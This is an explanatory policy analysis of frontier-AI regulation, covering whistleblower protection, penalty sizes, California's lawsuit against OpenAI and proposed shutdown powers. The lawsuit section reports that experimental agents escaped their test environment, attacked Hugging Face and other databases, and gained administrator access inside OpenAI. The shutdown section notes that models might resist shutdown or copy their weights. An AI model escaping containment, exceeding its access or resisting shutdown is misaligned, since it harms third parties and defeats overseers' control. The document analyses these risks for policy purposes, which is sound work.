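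Bullock's caution about private third parties is reasonable. If the law protected disclosures to any group that called itself a safety organisation, an employee could give trade secrets or security details to people with no duty to guard them. But the officials on California's list may not understand a technical warning as well as METR would. An employee who is unsure whether a strange result is dangerous has good reason to ask an expert before accusing her employer of breaking the law.

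Legislators could protect disclosures to a short list of evaluators who had accepted duties of confidentiality and security. California will soon have candidates for such a list, since SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). An employee who took a concern about catastrophic risk to a listed evaluator would be protected from dismissal, but not if she sent the same documents to a rival company. The rule would also have to protect employees who disclose irrelevant information by honest mistake, because people often have to describe a system to explain what is wrong with it.

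Developers can protect these employees without waiting for a law. When a company assigns someone to work with outside investigators, it can set out in writing what she may share, name a person who can quickly answer her questions about unclear cases, and promise not to punish her for sharing anything within those terms. If Korbak had had such a document, he and OpenAI could at least have argued about what it allowed.

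## Enforcing the rules through penalties, lawsuits and shutdown orders

A regulator who learns of a broken promise or a dangerous model can fine the developer, ask a court to order changes or, where the law allows it, make the developer switch the model off. So far, American states have let their officials impose only modest fines. California is trying to make up for this by suing OpenAI under older, general laws, and its governor wants a new power to order emergency shutdowns.

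### How large the fines are

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no penalty for those that don't. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two rival federal bills would impose daily penalties. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, rising to $10 million for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would allow up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model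 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table applies these maximums to a developer with an assumed turnover of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Share of a year's turnover | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, New York, and SB 315, Illinois | $3 million per later violation | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
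| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | 0.005% for each day | 26 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 0.05% for each day | 4.4 hours for each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill), defying an emergency order | $20 million per day | 0.1% for each day | 8.8 hours for each day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | 3% ($600 million) | 11 days |

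A daily penalty grows slowly if the company does nothing. At $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 600 days for the penalty to reach the European maximum.

In Europe, the maximum fine is never less than €15 million, which matters to companies with a turnover below €500 million because 3% of their turnover would be less than €15 million. For a start-up with €50 million in turnover, the maximum fine would be 30% of a year's revenue. American state penalties also take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies, but only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have the heavier duties, and for them $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

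### When a small fine still deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if obeying costs less than breaking it, after allowing for the chance of getting caught. Suppose that an incident report takes $50,000 worth of staff and lawyers' time, and that the state has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident. The expected fine for keeping quiet is

0.1 × $1 million = $100,000,

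so the company should file the report. A $1 million fine is large enough for most of what SB 53 requires, since writing documents and sending them to officials is cheap.

A $1 million fine is much too small to enforce promises that delay a product. If a company's safety framework promises two more weeks of testing for a model that would earn $3 million a day, keeping the promise costs $42 million. Even if the state were certain to catch it, the company would save $41 million by releasing the model early and paying the fine. Under the European maximum of $600 million, a 7% chance of paying the fine would be enough to make the company wait.

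Besides being fined, a company that breaks a safety law might lose government contracts or cautious customers, and people suing it over a later accident could point to the violation. These losses could easily exceed $1 million, but they depend on a public finding that the company broke the law, and no court has yet made one under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would also make it a crime to wilfully defy an emergency order. The risk of a criminal record may deter executives more than a fine that the company would pay.

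### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Around the end of that month, his office subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also asked the public to send in what they knew. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

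The state's account, which no court has tested, is in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It runs as follows:

1. OpenAI knew that its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, and it deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing them.
2. It assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact the test environment had exploitable flaws and the company was not following its own internal policies.
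3. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.
4. Agents later turned out to have attacked code databases, public information sites and foreign government databases containing health records. A swarm of them also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

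California argues that all this made the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it an unprecedented incident. The state says OpenAI itself had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which is a fairly good answer. But a company can foresee a type of accident without foreseeing how its own safeguards will fail, and the case may depend on what OpenAI's engineers knew in June and early July.

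### Why the state used older laws

The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, the state relies on OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about safety and on its agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

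Both laws suit an attack that nobody planned and that is not known to have killed anyone. The state doesn't have to prove that the attack meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Other states had already brought the same combination of claims against the company. Florida's earlier suit over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children includes claims for public nuisance and under that state's deceptive-practices law, as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports.

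The consumer-protection claim depends heavily on what OpenAI said. A developer that had never claimed its test environments were secure would be harder to sue for misleading people, even if its tests were more dangerous. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on such statements, but a judge would have to weigh the risks of training a frontier model against its benefits with little precedent to help, and would probably hear technical experts disagree about both.

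### What California is asking for

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to test safely, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation the state proves.

The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe

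80 × $2,500 = $200,000.

If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face as a separate violation, the penalty would be about $1.75 million. If it instead counted each customer who was reached by a misleading statement, a statement read by a million customers in California would bring a penalty of $2.5 billion. A judge would be unlikely to reach the largest figure simply by multiplying, but small penalties per violation can still add up to a large total.

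Taking away profits seems like a stronger remedy, but the amount would be hard to calculate. Nobody paid OpenAI to attack Hugging Face, so the state would have to show that careless testing saved the company money or brought a product to market sooner, and then estimate the resulting profit. A court order on testing would probably do more for public safety. For example, it could require a particular kind of containment and let the state return to court if OpenAI failed to provide it.

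### The dispute over the subpoenas

California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These contained only general descriptions of selected incidents. The central accusation reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) is obstruction, because OpenAI allegedly withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knows about.

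OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. He also said the lawsuit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint is reasonable, since Anthropic's models have also broken out of tests, but it could hurt OpenAI in court. If every major laboratory knew that agents might escape, the state will find it easier to argue that OpenAI should have expected it.

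Mint notes that on 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered. If the state's description of the subpoena responses is accurate, they are hard to reconcile with that promise. But a company can have legitimate reasons to negotiate over a subpoena, since detailed incident records might contain victims' names or details of unfixed security holes. A judge can now settle the dispute, and the lawsuit also gives the state a party's ordinary right to demand evidence from its opponent.

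### What the lawsuit suggests about SB 53

The vetoed SB 1047 would have clarified developers' legal liability, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakness of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

The lawsuit points to three gaps in SB 53. The law sets no minimum standard for containing a model during tests, so a developer with weak containment violates it only if the developer promised stronger containment in its own framework. The penalties section allows monetary penalties but not orders to change a practice. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but they have no duty to provide a full list of lesser failures, so Bonta had to request one by subpoena. Such a list could help an investigator see a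 pattern.

In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to expand the reporting rule to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Expanding the rule would address the most obvious problem, but it would not set a standard for containment or create the power to enforce one, so the agencies' other proposals matter more.

### Ordering a shutdown

Newsom presented the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. It proposes that every large developer prepare a plan for shutting down its models and have an independent evaluator test the plan. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the tests would look for ways the shutdown could fail. A model might resist or copy its weights elsewhere, or an outsider might gain access to the controls. A shutdown mechanism that a hacker could operate would itself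 be dangerous, since hospitals or banks might by then depend on the model.

The company would have the first duty to contain a dangerous model. The state could step in if the danger was imminent and the company could not or would not act. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account of the report, gives threats to life and major cyberattacks as examples. Officials could first tell a company to stop a training run, disable autonomous agents or restrict access, with a complete shutdown as the last resort.

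The table compares this proposal with the emergency order in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. A dash marks a term that Wiblin and Al Bayan do not specify.

| | California's proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The state | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Standard of evidence | — | A preliminary determination for a provisional order; a written finding for a final one |
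| Review | Company can go to court, but the order stays in force meanwhile | Fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order; then federal court |
| End of the order | — | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, or sooner if the danger passes; renewal needs a fresh finding |

California's legislators will have to fill in the missing terms, and the hardest to set is how much evidence an official needs before acting. Officials who must wait for proof that a catastrophe is coming will usually act too late, but letting them act on a hunch could ruin a company for no reason.

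It helps to compare the costs. A 45-day suspension would cost the company with a $20 billion turnover about $2.5 billion in revenue, if it had to stop selling everything. Suppose the feared catastrophe would do $100 billion in damage. The suspension would be worth ordering if it prevented a disaster with a probability above

$2.5 billion ÷ $100 billion = 2.5%.

For a $5 billion disaster, the probability would have to be about 50%. A fixed rule that danger must be "more likely than not" would be roughly right for the smaller disaster and far too strict for the larger one. Lost revenue is only a crude measure of the harm from a shutdown, because some customers could switch to a rival and others might suffer more than the company did. But whatever the exact figures, a larger disaster would justify a shutdown at a lower probability.

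Legislators could deal with this by letting the length of an order depend on the evidence. Three days without revenue would cost the same company about $164 million, so even a 4% chance of a $5 billion disaster would justify a three-day order. Officials could then gather better evidence before asking for more time. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, although 45 days is long for an order based on a preliminary determination.

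A narrow definition can easily defeat the purpose of a shutdown power, and the AI Kill Switch Act is an example. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. It applies to systems that an operator offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would apparently not have covered it. Even a well-drafted law would not have stopped the attack, which was over before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

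### What an order can reach

A shutdown order is fairly simple to enforce if a developer in San Francisco keeps its only copies of a model in its own data centres. This holds even if some of those data centres are abroad, because the judge can punish the company in California for failing to switch off a computer in Norway. Enforcement is harder when a foreign partner runs its own copy. The developer may have a contract that lets it revoke access, or it may have no technical means of doing so. The state report suggests planning shutdowns with cloud providers in advance, which would help when a model runs on rented machines.

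No order can recall published weights. California could tell the developer to take down its own copy and might be able to make local websites and cloud companies stop offering the model, but other people would keep their copies. An order also can't recall stolen weights or a model that has copied itself onto somebody else's server. Al Bayan reports that the state's experts concede how hard it is to disable models already running on independent servers.

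A foreign developer with no staff or assets in California could probably ignore an order. The state could try to stop local companies from doing business with the developer, but that would do more to limit Californians' access to the model than to limit the model itself.

A shutdown order is most useful during training and internal use, when the developer still has every copy of the model. But that is also when the state is least likely to know about a danger. Without good reporting or evaluators inside the company, the state could use its shutdown power mostly on models that were already widely known.

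### A cap on AI that develops AI

The report also deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of designing better ones. Some experts think this would make models more dangerous, because capabilities could improve faster than people could test them. A company would have to tell the state every three months how it divided its computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share.

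If a state caps the percentage of computing power that a company can use for AI systems doing research, the company can still increase the amount it uses by adding computing power. Suppose a company has 100 units and uses 30 of them for this research. A 20% cap would cut that to 20. If the company then tripled its computing power, it could use 60 units and still comply, twice as much as before the cap. To slow such research, the state would have to lower the percentage repeatedly or limit the amount directly.

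Defining AI research may be harder still. An agent that fixes a bug in training software, for example, might be doing research or routine maintenance. Wiblin warns that companies could avoid the cap by relabelling research as other work. The state would need evaluators who could check the labels against computing records. It would also have to decide whether safety research counts, because capping it could slow the work that regulators most want.

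The cap may be dropped during drafting. Wiblin, who considers it the most important part of the plan, notes that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra did not mention it when he welcomed the report. Becerra did mention state standards, independent verification, incident reporting and the shutdown power.

### The legislature's timetable

None of these recommendations is law. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. He told the Sacramento Press Club the same day that he would love to call a special session but needed "a partner". Three days later, Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he had not called one and that legislative leaders had not publicly committed themselves. The legislature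 returns on 7 December.

When a law takes effect depends as much on the procedure used to pass it as on the debate. A bill that passes in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. A law passed in a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends, so if the session ended on 31 December 2026, the law would take effect around the start of April 2027, nine months earlier. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, although some might insist on weaker rules in exchange for their votes.

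Becerra has promised to continue the work when he takes over in January. The bills may therefore survive even if no one acts on them in December, and legislators might use the extra weeks to write a standard of evidence and an end date for shutdown orders. Newsom has a personal reason to want to move quickly, since many people expect him to run for president.

### Federal preemption

Congress could displace much of this. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The clause is aimed at the three existing state laws on frontier models, although the word "new" could suggest that they survive.

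The clause would not affect generally applicable laws, so California's lawsuit, which relies on laws that apply to every business, would probably survive. The proposed shutdown power is less certain to survive. It falls outside transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but developers would surely argue that it interferes with the federal emergency order. The quarterly reports on computing power look much more like the transparency rules that states could no longer impose.

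Trahan's revised version would leave in place state laws that are more protective, so a 72-hour federal deadline would override California's current 15-day deadline but not the 48-hour deadline in the state's November proposals. The comparison would be less clear if a state had stricter rules on auditors' independence but a weaker standard for the audit itself, because a judge would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual clauses.

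Another difficulty is severability, which concerns what remains of a law after a court strikes down part of it. If Congress passed the bill and a court held its disclosure duties unconstitutional but left the preemption clause standing, there would be no federal disclosure rule and the states could not restore their own. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that ends preemption on any subject where a court blocks the federal duties. Supporters of a national rule have little reason to object unless they want no rule at all.

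### Constitutional objections

Even without a federal law, developers could challenge the state rules in court. Wiblin expects them to object on the grounds of free speech, California's reach beyond its borders, and the fairness of an immediate shutdown.

The free-speech argument is that a required safety report is speech, and the government may not normally force people to speak. Courts give the state more freedom to require plain facts from businesses, such as a food's ingredients. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a state law probably went too far when it made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that its safety framework resembles those reports, because judgements about catastrophic risk are also disputed. The date of an incident or the result of a test is much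 closer to a plain fact. SB 53 also lets a company describe its own approach, so the company need not endorse the state's opinions. The disclosure rules are therefore easier to defend than the social media law was, and legislators could strengthen them further by requiring more numbers and fewer explanations.

The objection about borders is strongest against a shutdown order. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. But that ban governed only sales inside California, while switching off a model would also end the service for a hospital in Ohio, whose patients can't vote in California. California could answer that the danger would come from a company and computers in the state, and that it may stop a dangerous activity there even if people elsewhere want the product.

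Governments can generally act in an emergency before holding a hearing, as long as a prompt hearing follows. California's plan would keep an order in force during an appeal, so the speed of the appeal matters, because a shutdown that lasted a year while the courts considered it would be a punishment even if the statute called it something else.

### One national rule or state action

The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary commitments. CSIS describes a sharp turn from President Biden's focus on safety to winning a race with China and removing burdensome rules. Trump has called the recent appeals to slow down a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters. His White House Accord relies on companies to keep unenforceable promises, and Newsom complains that this leaves companies to regulate themselves.

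Federal policy also includes the administration's unpublished framework for testing models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto AI model licensing system". A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a voluntary test as compulsory. If so, the government already has some power over releases, with no public criteria, no right of appeal and no duty to give reasons.

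There is a good case for a single national law. People use frontier models across state borders, and the federal government has intelligence agencies, weapons scientists and diplomats that states lack. Separate rules could also become expensive. If all 50 states required their own $2 million annual audit, the total would be $100 million a year, which is 0.5% of revenue for the company with $20 billion in revenue but 20% for one that had just reached $500 million. Two states might also give opposite orders about the same model. Some of the officials who enforce state law want federal rules as well. In September, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Congress to ask for immediate action on large models.

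The existing state laws create little burden of this kind so far. Their definitions are nearly identical, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will also meet California's. States have acted while Congress has not, and their experience can show national lawmakers which rules work. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues from history that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law over a period of years, as particular problems appear. This seems wiser than removing state rules before a federal replacement has proved effective, provided Congress moves quickly when two states' orders conflict.

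California has its own conflict of interest. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, so an official deciding whether to shut down one of those companies' models would know that a shutdown might cost the state money. But the companies can't easily leave. They would struggle to move thousands of researchers within a few months, and a state law can still apply to some companies that do business in California but are based elsewhere.

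### The FRONTIER Act at the end of this Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state rules for three years. Wiblin says he has heard in Washington that preemption is "basically off the table" for the rest of this Congress. This is one advocate's account of private conversations, but it is more plausible because the House and Senate would have only until early January to agree on a rewritten text that is still unpublished.

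The bill's sponsors could then reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats will control both chambers, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* notes. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and has said he would reject federal standards that stop states from setting stricter rules. A version that allows stricter state rules therefore has better prospects than the July text did. It would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
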